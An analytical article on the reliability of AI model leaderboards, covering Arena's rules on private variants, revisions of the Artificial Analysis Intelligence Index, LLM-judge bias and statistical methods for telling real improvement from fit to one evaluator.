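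The size of the style effect is uncertain because the regression may attribute votes to length when voters preferred the useful content, as on Showdown. The four features it controls for can also miss things that sway voters, such as emoticons like those the experimental Maverick used. LMArena later developed a similar control for the emotional tone of answers. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials, which could show voters the same content in different formats and measure the effect directly.

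Votes won by formatting alone may still reflect a real preference. Someone following a recipe may find a numbered list much easier to use than a paragraph. But another voter may take a neat layout as a sign of accuracy and regret the vote after checking the facts. Asking people again after they have used or checked both answers would help distinguish these cases. For most users, the right ranking probably lies between the ordinary one, which counts every effect of style as quality, and the controlled one, which counts none.

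Other corrections are easier to justify. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in May 2026 to count votes from battles that interrupt a visitor's chat with a single model. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each effect to its regression. Removing the left-side effect loses nothing of value, because an answer's position doesn't make it better.

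### Arena's rules since the disputes

After the Maverick episode, Arena's operators adopted stricter rules for matching the model they test to the one the public gets. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a developer to have a model listed shortly before its general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must make that model public within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The rule would not stop Meta from tuning a model for conversation, but Meta would have to release that model to keep its rank.

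The response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* was more limited. The table compares the study's five main recommendations with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as it appeared online in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Arena shares results for unreleased models only with their developers |
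| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters more evenly | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| Disclose which models have been retired | A public list |

Arena now labels a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This policy, adopted by September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), reduces the effect of luck but does not necessarily remove it. If a model has 3,000 votes from the private test and receives 2,000 new ones, the old votes still make up 60% of the total, so about 6 of the 9.8 points gained by picking the luckiest of ten variants remain. Calculating the public score from new votes alone would remove the error at once. Arena has done something similar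 at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but it gave no reason in its changelog.

Outsiders may also have less data for checking the ranking than LMArena once promised. The *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, committed LMArena to releasing every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Its policies since September 2025 mention releasing only a fraction of the data.

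Arena still gives developers conversations from the tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models. A developer that tests more variants therefore gets more training data as well as more chances of a lucky score. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

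## A composite index whose order changed with its tests

Changing the benchmarks or weights in a composite index can change the order of the models it ranks, even if the models themselves stay the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its Intelligence Index on 4 and 7 September 2026, just after the releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and again in late October. The table shows the reported scores of these two models and of Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model.

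| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August) | 66 | 61 | 63 |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 57 | 55 | – |
| 4.3 (7 September) | 53 | 53 | 51 |

Fable's lead over Astra shrank from 5 points to none. Opus 5 went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 2 points behind.

Each version of the index has its own scale, so the falling scores do not mean that the models got worse. When version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's article on the new version. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Fable 5.1 had scored one point more on version 4.1.1, but that difference doesn't show which model is better. Readers can compare only ranks and gaps between models tested on the same version, and even gaps need care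 because some tests spread models further apart than others.

### How weights reverse an order

An index score is a weighted average, so one model's lead over another is

lead = sum of weight × (first model's score − second model's score)

Suppose model P scores 70 and 50 on two tests, and model Q scores 60 and 58. At equal weights, P leads 60 to 59. With weights of 40% and 60%, Q leads 58.8 to 58. If the first test has weight w, P's lead is 10w − 8(1 − w), or 18w − 8, so P comes first only if w is above about 44%. Neither weighting is right in general, and someone whose work resembles the second test is better served by Q.

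If P were ahead on both tests, no choice of weights could put Q first. But one top model rarely beats another on every test. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, Astra led two, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led one, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

### What changed in versions 4.2 and 4.3

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, which consists of office tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks, and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models scored too high for the test to separate them. It had removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the same reason in June.

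The table shows each test's weight in percent. Tests marked with an asterisk have private questions or answers.

| Test | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase* (office projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA* (business software) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
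| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0* (changes to real software) | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt* (physics research) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, later HLE-Diamond | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience* (knowledge and false answers) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
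| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Version 4.2 moved about a third of the total weight. Version 4.3 kept the same weights but replaced two tests that made up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which covers more kinds of business work, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0. The company's methodology page lists a change in the software that connects models to the terminal, so the new tasks may not be the only reason Terminal-Bench results changed.

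Artificial Analysis says it made the revisions to test more realistic work, reduce saturation, and give developers less opportunity to train for the tests. It had planned many of the changes for version 5 but brought them forward because new models were appearing quickly. It had also held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Even so, it released version 4.2 a day after Astra's release, when it already had scores for both models. There is no sign that it chose tests to favour either model, but announcing tests and weights before a launch would rule out that possibility.

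The published results explain only part of Fable's shrinking lead. On GDP.pdf, Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 26.2%. At a weight of 10%, this 7-point difference gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage on the index. Fable was ahead on the other new test, AA-Briefcase. Halving the weight of GDPval-AA may have hurt Fable. Its predecessor, Fable 5, led that test in June with 1818 Elo points, compared with 1531 for GPT-5.5. If Fable 5.1 had a similar advantage over Astra, the lower weight would have removed a good part of its lead.

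In version 4.3, Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Fable 52.0%, which added another 0.7 points to Astra's side. If nothing else had changed, turning Astra's 2-point deficit into an exact tie would have required the two replacement tests to favour it by an average of about 13 points more than the old ones. But the real change may have been very small, because the index rounds to whole points. A lead shown as 57 to 55 could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and models tied at 53 could be almost a point apart.

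Sampling noise makes the tie even less informative. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so Astra's 7-point lead on it is about one standard error. The tie also doesn't reflect cost, which was $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable.

Changing the graders had a much smaller effect than changing the tests. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three tests worth 30% of the index, and updated τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed on top. These graders mainly check answers against a known solution, which requires less subjective judgment than choosing the better of two chatbot answers. However, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than Fable's lead on version 4.2.

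### Version 5 and the open-weight models

Version 5 put half the weight on new or replacement tests and raised the share of private questions or answers from 45% to 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, the same score it had on version 4.3. Several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell sharply. GLM-5.3 had scored at least 42 on version 4.3, ahead of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. On version 5, GLM-5.3 scored 32, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

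IT之家 reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 points, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The gap to the best model that people could already download was 26 points.

These changes are too large to be mostly noise. A rough calculation from the number of tasks in each version 5 test, excluding AA-Briefcase, gives an index score a standard error of up to 1.5 points. That makes a one-point lead unreliable, but it can't explain a 10-point fall while the leader's score stays the same.

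IT之家 says the open-weight models lost ground because public questions had raised their earlier scores. Developers may have trained on those questions or on close copies, much as they can tune a model to Arena. But the models could also have lost ground because the new tests spread models further apart or require skills that open-weight models lack.

Results on individual tests give mixed support to the idea that models were fitted to public tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. The difference is only about three of the 132 tasks, but DeepSeek's score certainly did not collapse on private questions. GLM-5.3 also did well on the private AutomationBench-AA tasks in September, scoring 62.2% to Astra's 68.5%.

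Kimi trailed by the most, among reported scores, on two public tests. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%, and that difference contributes 3.1 points to the 12-point overall gap between them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and Astra 63%. These results don't rule out overfitting to older tests, because Terminal-Bench-Science was new, and a public test is almost as good as a private one until developers have had time to train for it. Kimi also led the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, which could reflect overfitting to that test or real skill at command-line work.

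Harder tests can widen gaps without any such fit. Suppose a model solves a task with probability

P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

Two models with abilities of 2 and 1 solve 95% and 88% of tasks at difficulty −1. At difficulty 1.5, they solve 62% and 38%, so the gap grows from 7 points to 24. At difficulty 5, both fail nearly every task and the gap shrinks to 3. The order never changes, so greater difficulty alone can't explain a reliable reversal. It also can't fully explain version 5's results, because uniformly harder tasks would have lowered Opus 5.5's score too. To produce those results, the new tests would have to separate stronger from weaker models more sharply.

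There is some evidence that they do. Users can choose how much effort a model spends on a task. The highest and lowest settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 20 points apart on version 4.3 and 29 points apart on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range doubled to 20 points. Each range comes from a single model, so differences in training can't explain why it widened. However, memorized answers to public questions might have narrowed the range on the older version by helping the low-effort settings most.

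If version 5 stretches all gaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2, that could explain much of GLM-5.3's fall. Its gap behind Opus 5.5 grew from at most 16 points to 26, a factor of at least 1.6. The stretch would not explain why Kimi's gap grew from 3 points to 12. Some of Kimi's loss therefore probably comes from fit to the old tests or from weakness in the skills that the new ones added, such as scientific research in a terminal. FrontierCode's graders consider both whether the code works and whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

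### Data that would separate the explanations

The best test of whether a model has been fitted to public questions would compare its scores on public and private tasks drawn at random from the same collection. Suppose an open-weight model scores 60% on the public half and 45% on the private half, while a proprietary model scores 65% and 62%. The open-weight model drops 12 points more. Both halves have the same difficulty and test the same skills, so the likely cause is that the open-weight model was fitted to the public half. AutomationBench is a natural candidate for this test because its 657 private tasks were held out from a larger data set.

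Artificial Analysis could measure the effect of difficulty by comparing models on old and new tasks that a separate group of models solves equally often. If the open-weight models fall behind only on harder tasks, difficulty is the better explanation. If they fall behind on new kinds of work even at equal difficulty, they probably lack the skills for that work, provided that all the tasks are private.

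Scores for every model on every test in both versions of the index would show where the gap between two models grew, though not why. Each test's contribution to the gap is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight. For tests that stayed in the index, comparing these contributions before and after a revision separates the effect of new weights from the effect of new scores.

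### Limits of private tests

Private tests make it harder to train on the exact questions, but some protect less than others. CritPt's questions are public and only its solutions are private, so a developer could pay physicists to solve them. Even when the questions are private, a developer can train a model for that kind of task. Proprietary models also usually run on their developers' servers, so the developers could in principle see the questions during testing. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own hardware. There is no evidence that a developer has used this advantage.

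Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes either, and even careful testers make them. Artificial Analysis corrected answer keys in AA-LCR for version 4.2, and in November it regraded every model on CritPt after improvements to the grading. The index also depends more on the company's own judgment than before, because the company designed AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of version 5. Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI research, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests for the strongest models.

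### One scale across versions

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to compare models released years apart. The index uses the simplest form of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, with the logistic formula above. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks in a similar way.

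The method links tests through the models evaluated on both, much as Bradley–Terry scores can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If models A and B were evaluated on an old test and B and C on a new one, B's results connect the two tests. A low score on a hard test can then count for more than a high score on an easy one.

This solves the problem of changing scales, but the resulting score can still misrepresent a model's ability. If a developer trains a model on the answers to an old test, its higher score counts as greater ability. A single number also can't show that one model is better at physics and another at office work. Their order still depends on how many tests of each kind the common scale includes.

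## Telling improvement from fit to one evaluator

Suppose a developer trains a new version of a chatbot, and an LLM judge ranks it above the old version but human voters rank it below. If there are enough prompts and votes to rule out chance, three explanations remain. The judge and the voters may measure the same quality with different errors, they may measure different qualities, or one of them may be biased.

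### Three readings of a lasting disagreement

If two evaluators measure the same quality but rank models A and B in opposite order, one of them is wrong. Each evaluator's errors come from its particular prompts and format, so averaging many evaluators should bring the ranking closer to the truth. Removing a source of error should also make the evaluators' rankings more similar.

Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between benchmarks, so two benchmarks typically ordered about a quarter of model pairs differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, then gave every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing it. Within model families, the benchmarks went from strong disagreement to near-perfect agreement. Across all models, they report that the table of scores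 became essentially rank one, meaning that each score was close to one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark. In such a table, every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect on two mathematics tests without using any training data.

Much of the original disagreement therefore came from how well each model was prepared for each test. But fine-tuning shows how well a model could perform after further training, and most people use models as released. The result also may not extend to disagreements about which of two travel blogs is better, because benchmarks such as MMLU have known answers.

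If the evaluators measure different qualities, a claim that B is better than A needs to specify the quality. B may write more accurate answers and A clearer ones, and averaging more evaluators would only set the weight of each quality. The best evidence that evaluators measure different qualities is disagreement that varies with the type of task. On SEAL Showdown, for example, the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts but not overall.

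If one of the two evaluators is biased, its verdict on models A and B should count for less, and any claim that one model is better depends on the other evaluator. Researchers can look for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the responses, or by checking verdicts against known correct answers.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show how badly an accurate judge can rank models better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right and 4 more, and model B gets the same 84 right and 8 more, so their true scores are 88 and 92. If the models are graded against the judge's answers, A scores 96, because it agrees with the judge on the 84 questions both get right and the 12 both get wrong. B scores only 92. The ranking is reversed because each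 model loses a point for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

Dorner and colleagues reproduced this using GPT-4, which is 84% accurate on MMLU, to judge Claude Sonnet and several invented models that improved on Claude's answers. In a more realistic test with Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, as the judge, the order of the ten best models changed considerably but did not fully reverse.

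A judge that contradicts MMLU's answer key is clearly wrong, but most chatbot requests have no answer key. Without one, a judge that gives long answers higher scores may be biased or may be measuring a different quality. Which it is depends on whether length is part of what makes an answer good, and more data cannot settle that.

### The order that all trusted evaluators share

Without an agreed standard, "B is better than A" is a safe claim only if every trusted evaluator ranks B above A. The claim then holds however the evaluators are weighted. If even one ranks A higher, someone who cares mainly about what that evaluator measures has good reason to prefer A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same idea under the name "weak Pareto condition", which requires a combined ranking to put one model above another whenever every criterion does.

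This standard leaves many pairs of models unranked, especially close ones. The four judges in Magis-Bench, for example, agreed on only about half of its close pairs. Adding evaluators can only reduce the number of ranked pairs. If five evaluators each order a pair correctly 84% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 42% of the time.

A single poor evaluator can also block good conclusions, as GPT-6 Luna did with most of Claude Haiku's conclusions in Han and Kim's study. The standard therefore depends on knowing which evaluators to trust, which requires human labels or known answers. Even evaluators that all agree can be wrong if they share a bias, as judges on a panel often do.

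One way to handle unranked pairs is to name the evaluator in the claim. "B wins 54% of votes against A on English Arena prompts" can be true even if every LLM judge prefers A. Readers can then decide whether Arena's visitors resemble the people who will use the model. A claim like this is usually more useful than a general one to someone choosing a model for a particular job.

Naming the evaluator makes a claim accurate, but it does not show whether the model improved. "Model B gained 6 points on Arena-Hard" would be true even if B had only become better at getting high scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

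### Majority cycles and combined rankings

Combining the evaluators' rankings into one leaves fewer pairs unranked than requiring unanimity does. A majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges decided 21 of the 23 pairs for which voters had a clear preference, 20 of them correctly. But majority voting does not always produce a ranking.

Suppose three judges rank models A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever model is ranked first, a majority prefers another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Averaging the ranks does not help here, because every model has an average rank of 2.

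Gordienko and colleagues found real cycles in HELM MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam that also records speed and answer length. Three models had these results on questions about formal logic, where shorter times and answers count as better:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

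GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 23 models form 1,771 groups of three and a subject is counted if even one group forms a cycle. Accuracy and speed also conflict more than two judges' opinions of the same answers usually do.

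Ranking models by their average rank always gives an order, possibly with ties, but adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, the least accurate model, put GPT-3.5 fourth and Claude fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude's speed rank. Adding models caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Many benchmarks report a model's average win rate against the others, which produces the same ranking as average rank and has the same weakness.

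The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. With at least three models and two evaluators, no method can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

- produce a consistent order;
- respect unanimous preferences;
- order two models only by how the evaluators rank those two;
- avoid letting one evaluator decide everything.

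The theorem does not apply to averaging scores instead of ranks, because scores include the size of each difference. But the result then depends on the scales and weights, as the revisions of the Intelligence Index showed.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are often more orderly. Majority cycles cannot occur if the models can be placed on a line, say from fastest to most accurate, so that each evaluator has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Of any three models on such a line, no evaluator puts the middle one last. In the cycle of A, B and C, each model is last for one judge, so none can be the middle one. Gordienko and colleagues found this orderly pattern in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

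Combining evaluators' rankings works best when the evaluators measure the same quality and make unrelated errors. If they measure different qualities, the combined ranking depends on which quality the method of combination favors. A bias shared by most evaluators also carries over into the combined ranking. A model can still be fitted to the combined ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the tests in a benchmark as voters and training on chosen tests as manipulation of the vote. If a majority of three tests decides the winner, a model that wins one and narrowly loses two needs training on only one of those two to win overall.

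### Unexplained variance in Arena-Hard verdicts

Arena-Hard turns its verdicts into one Bradley–Terry score per model, so its final table can't contain a cycle. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that this step hides how unclear the verdicts are. They had four LLM judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They tried to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, first with a fixed weight for each criterion and then by adding squares and products of the scores.

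On average, about 55% of the variance in the overall verdicts remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. After conversion to Elo-style scores, the unexplained share was 0%. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion makes a ranking look much more certain than the judgments behind it.

Not all of the unexplained variance is error, however. The judges were told to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task, so a judge that did this well would not fit a formula with the same weights for every prompt. Also, in two of the settings, 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's verdicts were unreadable and counted as "no preference".

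The fall to 0% is also less surprising because averaging hundreds of verdicts cancels much of the variation between prompts. If the last calculation used one score per model, it had only about 12 data points, and a formula with 20 terms can fit any 12 points perfectly.

A higher Arena-Hard score shows that the judge prefers the new answers, but not that they are more correct. The study's scores on individual criteria may not help much either, since most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93. The judges may have been unable to tell the criteria apart, or the better models may have been better on every criterion.

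### Comparing a gain with the expected gain

A developer can look for fit by checking whether a gain carries over to a second evaluator as much as earlier gains did. Suppose a new version gains 6 points on the evaluator used during development and 0.5 on a second one, each with a standard error of 1.5. Among earlier models, each point gained on the first evaluator came with 0.8 points on the second. Then

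expected gain = 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points

shortfall = 4.8 − 0.5 = 4.3 points

standard error of the shortfall = √(1.5² + (0.8 × 1.5)²) = 1.92 points

The shortfall is about 2.2 standard errors. If the usual relationship held, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in 40.

This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent and that the slope of 0.8 is known exactly. If the slope has a standard error of 0.2, it adds 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points of uncertainty to the expected gain, and the shortfall drops to 1.9 standard errors. Selection also weakens the evidence. If the developer picked the top scorer from ten equally good versions, luck would account for about 1.6 of the 6 points, and the shortfall would be about 1.6 standard errors even with the slope known exactly.

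In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) developed a more complete test of this kind for benchmarks with known answers. They fit a curve to the scores of 20 reference models on the original benchmark and a reference benchmark, then use it to predict a model's original score from its reference score. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark should score 37% on the original but scores 72%, 35 points more. They resample both the questions and the reference models, so the result includes the uncertainty of the curve. On models they had deliberately trained on test questions, the method detected 98% of cases in which the gain did not extend to new questions of the same kind.

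Fit to a judge's preferences is harder to establish. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that a gap in scores between two benchmarks should be interpreted carefully when the second is a different test of the same task, because small differences between the tests can affect scores.

A shortfall can have several causes besides fit:

- The new version may have improved at something the second evaluator hardly tests, such as programming.
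- The second evaluator may have little room left at the top of its scale, so a slope from weaker models no longer holds.
- The earlier models may have improved at everything because they were larger, while the new version has one targeted improvement.
- The second evaluator may itself be biased against the new version's style.

The models used to estimate the slope may also have been trained more on the second evaluator's kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences in training can explain why one model family seems better than another. These differences can exist even if no model has seen the test itself.

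Even a gain that carries over fully to a second evaluator doesn't prove improvement, since both evaluators may reward the same padding. In the example, the second evaluator's result is also too imprecise to show much on its own. Its 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 3.4 points, so the new version could be slightly worse or clearly better.

### Old and new prompts, old and new judges

Two evaluators usually differ in several ways at once, so a developer can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Both versions of the model answer the prompts used in development and a fresh set of the same kind, and both the original judge and a new one compare the answers. This gives four measurements of the gain, which the next table illustrates with invented numbers.

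| Old prompts, old judge | Old prompts, new judge | New prompts, old judge | New prompts, new judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A real improvement on this kind of prompt |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Fit to the old prompts |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Fit to the old judge's preferences, or judges that value different qualities |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fit to this judge's verdicts on these prompts, or a lucky choice among versions |

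A model can fit the prompts because it memorized answers or because the version chosen happened to score well on them. A gain that remains with new prompts but disappears with a new judge is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to write long answers that only the old judge scores highly, or its reasoning may have improved in ways that the old judge detects and the new one misses. Having people examine some of the answers the judges disagree on would help decide between these explanations.

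The last pattern also takes more data to establish. If each gain has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the average gain on old prompts minus the average gain on new ones also has a standard error of 1.5, so a difference of 5 points is clear. To show that a gain is specific to one combination of prompts and judge, the developer has to calculate 6 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 5 points, which has a standard error of 3. Comparing the two versions directly and using the paired bootstrap should reduce these errors.

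The check works only if the new prompts are similar in kind and difficulty to the old ones. The easiest way to arrange this is to set some prompts aside at random before development starts. The new judge must also have different preferences from the old one. If Gemini Flash-Lite replaced Haiku, a model fitted to Haiku would still look improved, because the two judges have nearly the same preferences.

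The experiment that fine-tuned a model on Arena data measured only one of these four gains.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

If people's preferences are the agreed standard, human verdicts can show how biased a judge is on the models being compared. A judge's agreement rate is not enough to show this. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be wrong about a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement of 85% therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart, and guaranteeing it for models 2 points apart would require more than 99%.

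To correct the bias, people label a small random sample and the judge evaluates both that sample and many more prompts. Then

corrected score = judge's average on the other prompts + (people's average − judge's average) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge prefers B to A on 60% of 5,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, the judge prefers B on 61% and people prefer B on 54%. The corrected figure is 60 + (54 − 61) = 53%, so most of B's lead came from the judge's bias.

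The correction is only as precise as the small sample allows. If the judge and people agree on 75% of the 200 prompts, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, slightly worse than the 3.5 points from using the human labels alone. A better version relies on the judge only as far as its verdicts correlate with people's. If ρ is this correlation, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

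1 / (1 − ρ²)

In this example, ρ² is about 0.25, so the 200 labels with the judge are about as informative as 260 without it. Establishing a 53–47 preference would take far more, about 800 labels with the judge and about 1,070 without it.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Even a perfect correction can then at most double the value of each label, however many verdicts the judge gives. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain was below a factor of two in nearly every case, and often well below. The main exception was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

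The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make the labels up to four times as valuable. Other corrections use more information about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, models how often a judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones, and lets these rates differ between kinds of output.

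A developer can't reuse the correction for judge bias from an earlier version, because the bias can differ from model to model. Training a model to score well with the judge would make this worse, since the bias would grow with each version while the old labels still indicated a small bias.

The labels must also come from people who apply the intended standard. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to poorly instructed crowdworkers as well as to LLM judges. Correcting a judge with Arena votes would shift it towards what Arena's visitors like. A developer who wants to know whether a model has become more accurate needs labels from people who checked the facts.
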